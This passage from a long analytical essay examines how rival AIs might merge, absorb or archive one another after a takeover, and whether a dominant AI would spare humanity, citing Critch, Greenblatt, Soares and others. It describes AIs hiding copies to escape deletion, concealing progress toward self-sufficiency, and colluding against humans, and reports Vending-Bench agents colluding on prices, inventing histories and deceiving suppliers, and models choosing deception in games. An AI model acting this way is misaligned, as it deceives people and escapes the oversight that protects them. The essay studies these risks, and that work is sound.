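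If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, which is in effect a bet between them. Each is 90% confident of winning, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

A robot with fixed weights cannot make this bet, because the colour never affects its decision. It splits the cake if Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, gives her everything if her weight is higher, and gives Bob everything if it is lower.

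Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives a rule that does work. The machine uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. Whenever it observes something, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given the observation. In the cake example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the cake turns out to be red, which Alice had given a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake.

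Dai's original proposal would miss this gain. He suggested averaging the two AIs' beliefs and separately averaging their utility functions. With equal weights, a robot built this way would split the cake whatever its colour, and Alice and Bob would each get 20.

Under Critch's rule, a merger of near equals could end up looking much like an absorption of the weaker or less well-informed party. Suppose that A and B again have logarithmic utilities and starting weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Ten events then happen, and A had given each a probability of 60 per cent and B only 50 per cent. Each event multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 1.2, so after ten of them B's weight has fallen from 30 per cent to about 6.5 per cent. If the merged AI still holds most of its resources, it will now devote very little of them to B's aims. This requires no cheating, and B would have signed the agreement willingly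 because it expected its own forecasts to be better.

This drift requires the two sides to keep disagreeing even though each knows what the other believes, and Critch assumes that they do. Two very capable AIs that shared their evidence might have few such disagreements. If so, their weights would hardly change.

Critch's practical concern was that countries might rush to build rival AIs because they could not agree on what a shared one should do. The harder it is to negotiate over a shared AI, the more likely the parties are to build separate ones and compete. AIs considering a merger would also be more likely to compete if the terms were hard to negotiate, and they face some additional difficulties.

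### Could AIs make such a deal?

Dai's argument assumes that an AI can take out its utility function and combine it with another's. Present AI systems have no utility function that can be removed in this way. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights (unrelated to the bargaining weights above), and no identifiable set of those numbers is a list of the model's goals. Gatlen's critique *AI-2027 Response* argues that a model's values are fused with the rest of its structure and would be very hard to extract and transplant. Gatlen gives a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would need more than a year to do this for its own values with over 99 per cent accuracy. Gatlen calls this figure an intuition, and nobody has measured how long it would take.

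One reply is that the AIs could merge without a formula by negotiating a written description of the successor's goals and training the successor to follow it, much as developers try to do today. Another is that AIs whose goals were easy to separate from their skills might outcompete the rest, because only they could merge. Both replies assume that an AI can reliably give another AI the goals it intends. Human developers cannot yet do this, and an AI would have to learn how before it could safely give a successor control of everything it owned.

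Checking the other side's work is probably harder still. Gatlen points out that a weaker AI might be unable to tell whether a stronger partner had hidden something in the successor's design. Used-car buyers face a similar problem and usually respond by offering less. To make up for the risk, the weaker AI might demand such good terms that the stronger one would refuse.

Some experiments show that cooperation is easier when one side can read the other's plans. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma by submitting their strategies as Python programs. Each program could read its opponent's code before acting, so it could cooperate only with programs that would cooperate in return. The best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about such code, and populations of models settled into approximately stable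 sets of strategies. But a short Python program is readable in a way that a neural network isn't. A model could submit an honest-looking program and still behave differently outside the game.

An AI could not safely rely on what its rival told it. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) tested whether models would deceive other models. In a game about peer evaluation, every model chose deception over confession every time, without being told to. These models are now old, and their behavior in a game may not carry over to a negotiation over the future of the world, but two AIs that behaved this way would need a way to check each other that did not depend on trust.

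Gatlen suggests that AIs might prefer a lottery to a joint successor. Suppose a fight would leave the stronger AI in control 40 per cent of the time, leave the weaker one in control 10 per cent of the time, and destroy both the rest of the time. They could instead agree to delete one of themselves by lottery, with the stronger having an 80 per cent chance of surviving and the weaker 20 per cent. Each would double its chance of winning, and neither would have to combine its values with the other's. But the loser could refuse to be deleted, or could have hidden a copy of itself, and no outside authority could enforce the result. Powell found the same difficulty with drawing lots for a throne.

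Being able to copy themselves could make AIs less trustworthy partners than states. An AI could promise to shut down but leave a copy running in a data centre its partner didn't know about, whereas a government cannot easily hide its territory. An AI whose developers could still switch it off or retrain it would also have little to offer a partner, because it could not guarantee what it would be or do next month.

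Current AIs cannot merge in Dai's sense, and even if later AIs overcome these obstacles, they may do so gradually. People might then see power becoming concentrated and respond before any group of AIs could act as one. People might also hand over most important decisions while AIs were only slightly better than humans at cooperating, so trade and law would still be useful to the AIs. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of an abrupt merger, but a weaker objection to a merger happening at all, because coordination could keep improving until separate systems act as one, and early signs help only if people act on them.

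### Two fictional mergers

The best-known description of such a merger is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which an American and a Chinese AI secretly have goals that their developers did not intend. In 2029 the two countries agree to end an arms race by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe that it will want both nations to flourish, but it embodies a compromise between the two AIs, which would rather share the future than fight over it.

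The scenario offers a possible answer to the problem of who hands over first. Each country gradually replaces its hardware with chips that run only the new AI, Consensus-1. If one side breaks the agreement when the job is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure already running Consensus-1, as well as everything its rival has. Either side could hide a data centre, but once most of the hardware was running Consensus-1, the AI would help to find it. The authors think designing such an AI is impossible today but would become easy once developers had learned to align very advanced AIs.

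AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes two different arrangements. In the first, an American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it so that it can join forces with a Chinese AI, Deep-1. Their arrangement is closer to an alliance than to the corporate merger the story compares it to. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs work side by side in the same company, and each AI stays loyal because neither could take power alone.

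That arrangement is no longer enough when a third AI, loyal to the United States, becomes a serious rival. The three agree to divide the resources of space, with 50 per cent going to the Chinese AI and 25 per cent each to Agent-4 and the American AI. They build another Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. The American side would probably have won a war, but it accepts a quarter because it fears losing everything and wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. The logarithmic example had the same weakness. Enforcement also requires special chips. Making enough of them takes most of a year, and for the first few months the world has to shut down about 90 per cent of its AI computing power.

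These scenarios are useful for finding steps that a simple model leaves out, such as making the chips. They are not evidence that AIs would merge, because their authors chose what happened. The second scenario uses Consensus-1 from the first. Its author tried an ending without it, ran into problems, and admits that this may only show a lack of imagination.

### Taking a rival's skills without its consent

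A merger gives the weaker AI something in return for its resources. A much stronger AI might not need to offer anything, because it could seize the rival's hardware and run copies of itself there, as the blogger Benjamin Hoffman points out in *Paths to singleton*.

In Hoffman's simple model, each of many AIs can spend its effort on improving itself, trading, attacking or defending. An AI attacks when it expects to gain more from the captured resources than from any other use of the same effort. Each victory adds to its resources, so it may be able to conquer its rivals one after another. The other AIs could prevent this by joining forces to punish any attacker, but only if they noticed the attack in time.

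One of the weaker side's two possible defences is to negotiate a surrender. Hoffman imagines a loser that controls 30 per cent of the two AIs' combined resources, and a conqueror that changes its own utility function so that it wants to spend between nothing and 30 per cent on what the loser wanted. This is a merger on unequal terms, which get worse for the loser as its chances in a war fall. In the earlier example, B could hold out for at least 24 per cent. If A's chance of winning rose from 70 to 99 per cent, and war still destroyed a fifth of everything, B would settle for as little as 0.8 per cent.

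The weaker AI could also defend itself by altering its programs or hardware so that they stop working for anyone else. This would deter an attacker trying to acquire its skills, but not one trying to eliminate it. A stronger AI might also have stolen a copy before the weaker one detected the danger.

If the dominant AI does get access, it might take over the rival's skills using two existing techniques, both invented for ordinary engineering purposes.

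In *distillation*, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They send the teacher many questions, record the answers, and adjust the student until it gives similar ones. If they can see the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word, the student can learn from those probabilities too. The teacher is usually the stronger model, but a dominant AI could also learn from a weaker rival that was better at one thing. For example, it might query a medicine-designing AI about thousands of molecules but not about that AI's goals.

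Distillation is therefore much better suited to copying skills than aims, though it may transfer some aims too. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The researchers called this subliminal learning. A dominant AI that distilled a rival might accidentally pick up some of the rival's inclinations in the same way. But the effect generally disappeared when the two models had started from different base models, as rival developers' systems normally would. The experiment also transferred a single preference, which is much less than a complete set of aims.

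*Weight merging* combines the numbers inside two networks, often by averaging them. It can work well when both models are modified versions of the same original. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging several such models often gave a more accurate one, which they called a "model soup".

Models trained separately usually cannot be merged by averaging their weights. For example, one small network might have a first unit that responds to colour and a second that responds to shape, while another network does the same job with the units in the opposite order. Averaging the networks unit by unit produces two identical units, each responding half to colour and half to shape. The combined network can no longer tell colour from shape, although both originals could. Researchers can sometimes rearrange the units to match before averaging, but this is much harder for large networks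 with different designs.

Even where averaging works, it does not produce the merger Dai described, because a network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. A model made from 70 per cent of one network's weights and 30 per cent of another's need not pursue their goals in that ratio. Some dispositions from each might survive, and others might vanish or combine unpredictably. The rival's goals would be reliably preserved only if somebody tested for them and corrected the result, which a conqueror would have no reason to do unless it had made a deal.

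A dominant AI can also stop running a rival and keep its weights, an option that conquerors of people never had. In the 2026 scenario, the Chinese company freezes every running copy of Agent-4 but saves the weights in case it changes its mind. This is not absorption, because the archived AI does no work, and it is not elimination, because the AI can be run again. Storage costs so little that a dominant AI might keep almost every rival it defeated, if only because it might later want one of them to answer a question. Each rival's aims would remain intact in the archive but have no effect.

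### How competing AI agents behave now

Researchers can already watch AI agents compete, though for much smaller stakes. Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, is one of the most informative tests. A model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

In a July 2026 round, the agents could email one another, trade and send money. TechFeed reports that they knew their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The agents reached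 an agreement easily but had no way to make it binding.

Two months later, newer models behaved differently towards each other. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four Arena games in which none of the three models colluded, but all deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Four games are too few to say much about any model's general tendencies.

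The case closest to absorption involved another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The competitor would have stayed in business but lost control of an essential input, which is roughly how a tsetse fly controls its bacteria. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

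Agents do not seem to need a common design to collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) ran a 30-round market with five buyers and five sellers, all of them language models. Sellers running a mix of models were not always less prone to collusion than sellers all running the same one. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were significantly more willing to compromise with buyers than GPT-4.1 sellers were.

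Strategy games add some evidence about ruthlessness. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which is mainly about simulated nuclear crises, summarises an earlier tournament in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even though this was disastrous against hostile opponents, and Claude adapted to its opponent. The tournament was evolutionary, meaning that successful strategies took up a larger share of later rounds, so losing strategies could die out without any winner deciding to eliminate them.

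None of these experiments tests the choice between absorbing a rival and destroying it. In Vending-Bench, the year ends and the winner never has to decide what to do with the losers. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) finds that economic and strategic simulations are generally still small and tightly restricted, often with only two agents in a market and a fixed procedure for dealing with each other. A direct test would give the winner control of a loser's money, customers and software, and let it keep the loser running, copy parts of it or delete everything. Researchers could then vary the cost of replacing the loser's skills and see whether the winner's choice changed.

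## Would a dominant AI keep people and their institutions?

An AI that had defeated or merged with every rival AI would still share the world with about eight billion people and their governments, companies and courts. How it treated them would depend partly on whether it needed them. At first it would probably rely on people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. Later, machines might do all that work, leaving people with nothing to offer that the AI could not make for itself.

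### While machines still need people

An AI would be self-sufficient if it and its machines could keep running, repairing and replacing themselves without any humans. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes this as a fairly late milestone that AIs would have to reach before they could drive humanity extinct. An AI that killed everyone sooner would run out of electricity and spare parts.

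During this first period, the AI has a lot to gain from co-opting people and institutions. Engineers will keep the grid running if they feel safe and well paid, but may flee or sabotage it if they are frightened. A government that already collects taxes and directs the police saves the AI from having to build an administration, as the Inca hierarchy did for Pizarro. In return, the AI could offer officials money, new medicines or help against their opponents.

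However, an AI could need some people without needing everyone. Asterisk also raises the questions of how many humans a given population of AIs would need, and whether those humans would need expertise or could just follow the AIs' directions. An AI that needed 50 million workers, for example, would need fewer than one person in a hundred. If it could talk an untrained person through any repair, it could also replace any worker who refused. The AI would still depend on people as a group but could do without any one of them, so their bargaining power would depend on acting together. Rome kept the Latin cities weak by banning their joint councils, and an AI that controlled people's communications could divide them more thoroughly.

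The workers' position would also weaken over time, because every robot factory they built would bring forward the day when the AI no longer needed them. Because of the commitment problem, workers who saw this coming would do best to resist early. The AI would therefore have a reason to hide its progress towards self-sufficiency.

### The argument for elimination

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He quotes his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the proof about indifferent agents in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

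His first reason concerns energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living things on a square metre of the Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. If so, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. That is tiny compared with what an AI could collect in space. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts the Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that captured all of the Sun's light would collect ten days' worth of the Earth's share in less than a thousandth of a second.

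Soares replies that an indifferent AI would take the energy of both the Sun and the Earth, like the agent in his earlier proof. Collecting the Sun's light would also freeze the Earth, so people would die even if the AI had no use for their bodies.

Soares's second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all or making every machine robust against whatever they built next. One reader of the essay disagreed, arguing that several AI guards for each person would use little energy compared with a human body. Guards that used so little energy would remove this reason for killing people, but an indifferent AI would still have no reason to keep them.

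The third reason is that trade protects people only while they are the best available trading partners. America had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced most of them. A paper summarised by the Hoover Institution covers some 6,000 years of horses and technology, and finds that technology first raised the number of horses and then caused it to collapse. People's usefulness to a growing economy is therefore poor evidence that they will be safe in it later. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can turn the same matter into a better partner, or into a machine it doesn't have to pay.

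Many of the remaining horses survive because some people are fond of them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that an AI would keep people around only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them in particular. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right aims.

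The argument is hard to fault for an AI that is self-sufficient and totally indifferent. Critics mostly dispute the assumption of total indifference, and some also doubt that people would stop being useful as soon as an AI became powerful.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists have an old answer to the fear of a partner who is better at everything. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour designing parts or repairing machines:

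| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up half a design. The person therefore has a *comparative advantage* in repairs, and both gain if the AI trades three designs for each repair. In an hour, the person makes two repairs and receives six designs instead of making one. The AI gives up six designs for those repairs instead of 20.

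The argument from comparative advantage depends on the AI's time being scarce. In the example in Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, a radiologist should keep the tasks that need the most judgement, because the computing power needed for those tasks could be used to diagnose thousands of other scans. The theory does not determine how the two sides share the gains, as the same essay notes.

Those gains may be too small to live on. The AI in the example will never pay more than ten designs for a repair, because it gives up only ten designs by doing the repair itself. If it builds specialised robots that reduce this to 0.6 designs, the person can earn at most 1.2 designs an hour. If food and housing require 1.5 designs for each hour worked, the person will starve despite having a job. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the more general point that the theory identifies who should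 do which task to maximise output, but the wage need not be enough to live on.

The person also uses resources the AI might want. Suppose the land and energy that keep the person alive could instead run machines producing 50 designs an hour. Under the original terms of trade, trading saves the AI 14 designs an hour, so it would gain 36 more an hour by ending the trade and taking the land and energy. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the European conquest of America, where the labour of native people was not necessarily worth more to the conquerors than the land those people held.

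*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the standard result on comparative advantage assumes each side can refuse to trade. Horses could not leave their owners, so they never traded with them. In the economist David Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit of cloth and one of wine, and Portugal needs 170. Either can reject a bad offer and make both goods itself. If England conquered Portugal, it should still give the Portuguese the jobs they did relatively well, but it could keep everything they produced.

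*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. It argues that human labor will keep some value because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and will own the wealth that automation creates. This may be right for an economy where people keep their property, but after a takeover they would keep only what the AI allowed.

### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humanity often point out that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks they misidentify the obstacle to trade, because ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as clearing pipes, sealing cracks and chasing other insects off crops.

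Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs around $3, and she budgets $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour, so using ants might well be cheaper.

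The deal fails because nobody can explain it to the ants, who may also be unable to remember an agreement for five minutes. Both sides would benefit if people could tell the ants that, if they left the house, its owner would put out honey in the garden and not poison them. An AI could easily send people messages like this, so Grace concludes that our relationship with AI will differ in an important way from our relationship with ants.

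She concedes that ants have an advantage over us because they can do many things humans can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people do. An AI might even work out how to talk to ants and trade with them for longer than with us. But she sees no reason to expect people to become useless as soon as AI becomes powerful, and they might keep various niche jobs for some time.

Her argument applies while machines still need people, and Soares's applies afterward. Getting out of the way could be a valuable service in both periods, and even a person with no useful skills can leave a building site without a fight. This cooperation is worth something to the AI only if removing people by force would take more resources than giving them somewhere to go. Communication also makes threats possible. Someone who could talk to ants might threaten them into leaving the house instead of offering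 them honey.

### How many people might die

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tries to put numbers on these arguments in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50 per cent of people would die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and none of the figures comes from data.

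He excludes cases in which AIs gain power through deals with people and mostly honor those deals. He counts it as a death if an AI alters someone against their will so much that they become effectively a different person. He also counts uploading (scanning a brain and running it as software) as death unless the person would accept it on reflection.

Greenblatt considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
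|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill or transform people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% |

Industrial expansion would kill people as a by-product. Waste heat from factories covering the planet might boil the oceans, or the AI might dismantle the Earth for materials. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that everyone would die if the AI had all the power and no reason to prevent this.

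But Greenblatt thinks the AI would give up very little by sparing people. It could build shelters, move people into them and carry on, which would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. A delay matters because distant galaxies are gradually moving out of reach as the universe expands. This takes billions of years, so he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. Leaving the Earth habitable would mean giving up more than building shelters would, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

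Keeping people alive would take so little that even a slight reason might be enough for an AI to do it. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that an AI would have such a reason. He puts the chance that a slight reason would not be enough at 20 per cent, then lowers it to 15 because some AIs would have a much stronger one. The chance that an AI has a reason and acts on it is then 0.85 times 0.85, so people have a 72 per cent chance of being safe from industrial expansion. He raises this to about 75 per cent because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which leaves the 25 per cent risk in the table.

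A slight reason to keep people and their institutions could be insufficient if the AI was very impatient, or if several AIs were racing and none could risk a month's delay. An AI might also never act on such a reason, just as people and organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities.

The second cause is an AI that actively wants to harm people. Its training data are full of humans, so it might pick up strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely. The third cause is the takeover itself, which could kill almost nobody or most of the population. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people because they would have more to fear from the survivors.

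The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the average death toll to about half the population. This average does not mean that a death toll of one half is a likely outcome.

### Would a slight concern be enough?

An AI might not keep people even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. Yudkowsky observes that the businessman Bernard Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it, although his fortune was $170 billion at the time. The sunlight that reaches Earth is the same proportion of the Sun's output as $77 is of that fortune.

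Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures in a reply to Soares. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving nature or honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano thinks most minds have messy preferences, and an AI could easily have some small preference about the civilisation that created it. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent.

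Both comparisons use human behaviour to predict an AI's. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) objected that a slight preference for something need not lead to spending a small share of the budget on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit money on apples. Similarly, an AI might like the Earth's people a little and still prefer the extra galaxy it would lose through a month's delay.

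Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a little to respect the wishes of beings who already exist. Most people would not kill a planet of aliens to gain a galaxy, even if they could do a lot of good with it. This kind of concern would be enough to protect people, but his critics doubt that present training methods produce it. They add that an AI could care about people in the wrong way. It might replace them with imitations that need fewer resources and constantly praise it, or improve the Earth according to some measure that left no room for them. Soares would not count the survival of such imitations as the survival of humanity.

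Much of Greenblatt's optimism also depends on other civilisations. An AI might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. Or it might engage in *acausal trade*, a proposed form of exchange between parties that can never communicate, in which each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. In the discussion that followed, he estimated that trade accounts for perhaps 60 per cent of the chance that an AI would have enough motive to keep humans alive, and the AI's own preferences for the other 40 per cent. Soares finds it plausible that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he has never found the theory behind acausal cooperation convincing.

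The estimate is very sensitive to this disagreement. Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at about 35 per cent. If nobody else offered it anything in return for sparing people, the calculation above would become 0.35 × 0.85, or a 30 per cent chance of safety instead of 72. Industrial expansion would then kill a high fraction of people in about 70 per cent of takeovers. He also raised his overall estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people from about 25 to 35 per cent.

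Other critics expect the takeover itself to be deadlier. They argue that an AI only slightly stronger than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and competing AIs, and that a lethal virus could remove them all at once. Greenblatt answers that human coups usually kill few people, and that if an AI gained power gradually, killing people would only provoke resistance. His critics reply that coup leaders want subjects to rule, and Greenblatt responds that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few subjects.

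The order of events probably matters more here than the comparison with coups. An AI that depends on people would harm itself by killing most of them, and an AI that nobody can threaten has little need to kill them. The danger lies in between, when machines can already replace people but people can still harm the AI. An AI that became invulnerable before it became self-sufficient would never pass through that stage. Christiano adds that conflict between AIs could make the stage longer and worse. An AI fighting an equal might seize farmland or poison the air to gain a few days, even if it would have spared people in peacetime. He considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover.

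John Clark Levin (2026) thinks Greenblatt underestimates the deaths because he expects too many intermediate outcomes. Levin argues that people would fight an AI that was boiling the oceans, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Societies also tend to limit damage until their hospitals, power grids or armies fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Levin compares this to fatal air crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people, because current models often defy humans while in confused or self-consciously malicious states.

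Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence leads to extinction or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. From this he derives an expected death toll of around 89 per cent given a takeover. This calculation counts only the first two groups as takeovers, and it gives 89 per cent if the second group's death toll averages half the population, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 0.89. If 20 of the remaining 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the expected toll would fall to about 58 per cent.

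Intermediate outcomes are also more common in conquests than in air crashes. Mexico lost most of its people after the Spanish conquest, and the Mongols emptied some cities while sparing others. These conquerors did not exterminate everyone, largely because they wanted subjects, so Levin's prediction of extremes is more convincing for an AI that no longer needs subjects.

### Would there be a war first?

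These estimates assume that a takeover has already succeeded. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, examines an earlier stage, when AIs and humanity have roughly comparable power, and argues that the usual obstacles to a peaceful bargain would be especially severe. He leaves out much stronger AIs because bargaining models don't apply when one side is far more powerful than the other, as people are compared with ants.

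Humans and AIs would struggle to agree on who would win a war between them. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it is to win a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Such a war might be fought mainly over data and networks, and biological weapons would be useless against software. AIs might also analyse the same evidence differently from people. Goldstein expects many humans to be overconfident because they think of AIs as tools that could never be opponents, and people certain of victory would see no reason to offer AIs anything.

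The second obstacle is the commitment problem, which would be severe because AI keeps improving, sometimes in sudden jumps. Some of the most important bargains would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AIs in every later dispute, while letting AIs improve themselves, even within limits, would weaken humans. A compromise would make the shift smaller but wouldn't prevent it.

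A war could also be hard to limit. Goldstein gives an example in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both do best if both choose limited war, but each should choose it only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

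Human enemies often reach that level of confidence through *focal points*, obvious stopping places such as a river, a border or the line between soldiers and civilians. These work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AIs might have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing theirs, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

Goldstein suggests measuring AIs' capabilities better, limiting how fast they improve, and building institutions that give them a reason to keep the peace. He considers giving them a territory, such as Antarctica, or a vote. He also recommends letting AIs own property and make enforceable contracts, a proposal he developed with the legal scholar Peter Salib in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). An AI that can earn and keep money can buy what it wants instead of seizing it, and would lose a source of income if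 it started a war. These rights would also let AIs refuse a bad bargain, as Ricardo's trading partners can but horses can't.

The proposal depends on courts that can enforce contracts against both sides, so it could help only before any AI became dominant. It might also speed up the shift in power that Goldstein worries about, because AIs could use their earnings to buy more computing power.

### Looking for precedents

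Forecasters often start with a *reference class*, a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict, and adjust the resulting figure for what is different this time. Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) applies this method to AI that surpasses human abilities. Its average estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 range from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. Its average estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control range from about 16 to 26 per cent.

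The table shows his weighted averages over fifty years. A dash means that the class offers no estimate.

| Reference class | Extinction | Share under AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier major inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | – |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
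| Governments and companies | – | 20% |

His extinction figure for inventions shows how he estimates the probability of something that has never happened. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinction, his method gives the next one a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of causing one. That is about 6 per cent after seven such inventions and about 0.6 per cent after eighty, so the estimate depends on whether one counts broad categories of invention or individual ones.

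The range from 0.03 to 4 per cent comes from averaging the same evidence in two ways. The ordinary average is 3.75 per cent. The geometric average, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, is 0.03 per cent because it gives very small numbers much more influence.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing whichever class suits it. In Freitas-Groff's own example, about half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived. There are eight living species of great ape, and the seven besides humans have apparently caused no extinctions, so he also divides that share by eight and gets 6 per cent. Dividing by the 450 species of primate gives 0.1 per cent. Choosing between these figures requires judging whether a superhuman AI would resemble a human or an average primate, which is most of what the forecaster wanted to find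 out.

Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparisons someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be. This is a fair defence of the method as a starting point, which is all he claims for it.

He regards the gap between AI control and extinction as the distinctive result. The choice of classes partly creates this gap, so it is weaker evidence for absorption than it might seem. Governments and companies consist of people, so they could never have taken control of resources by eliminating everyone. The arithmetic is also rough. The average of 30.5 per cent for AI systems is lower than the smallest figure that went into it, 34.3 per cent, so it cannot be a true average.

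These percentages are also estimates of overall risk, whereas Greenblatt's applies only if a takeover has happened. If the chance of a takeover were 15 per cent, his 25 per cent chance of extinction after one would imply an overall risk of nearly 4 per cent, close to the top of Freitas-Groff's range of averages.

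## What would absorption leave of human institutions and values?

Greenblatt's rough guesses imply that, on average, about half of humanity would survive if misaligned AIs seized power. The survivors would have lost control of the world, but they might still own houses, vote in elections and practise their religions. How long they could do so would depend on whether the AIs had a reason to let them.

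### Living off property under the AIs' law

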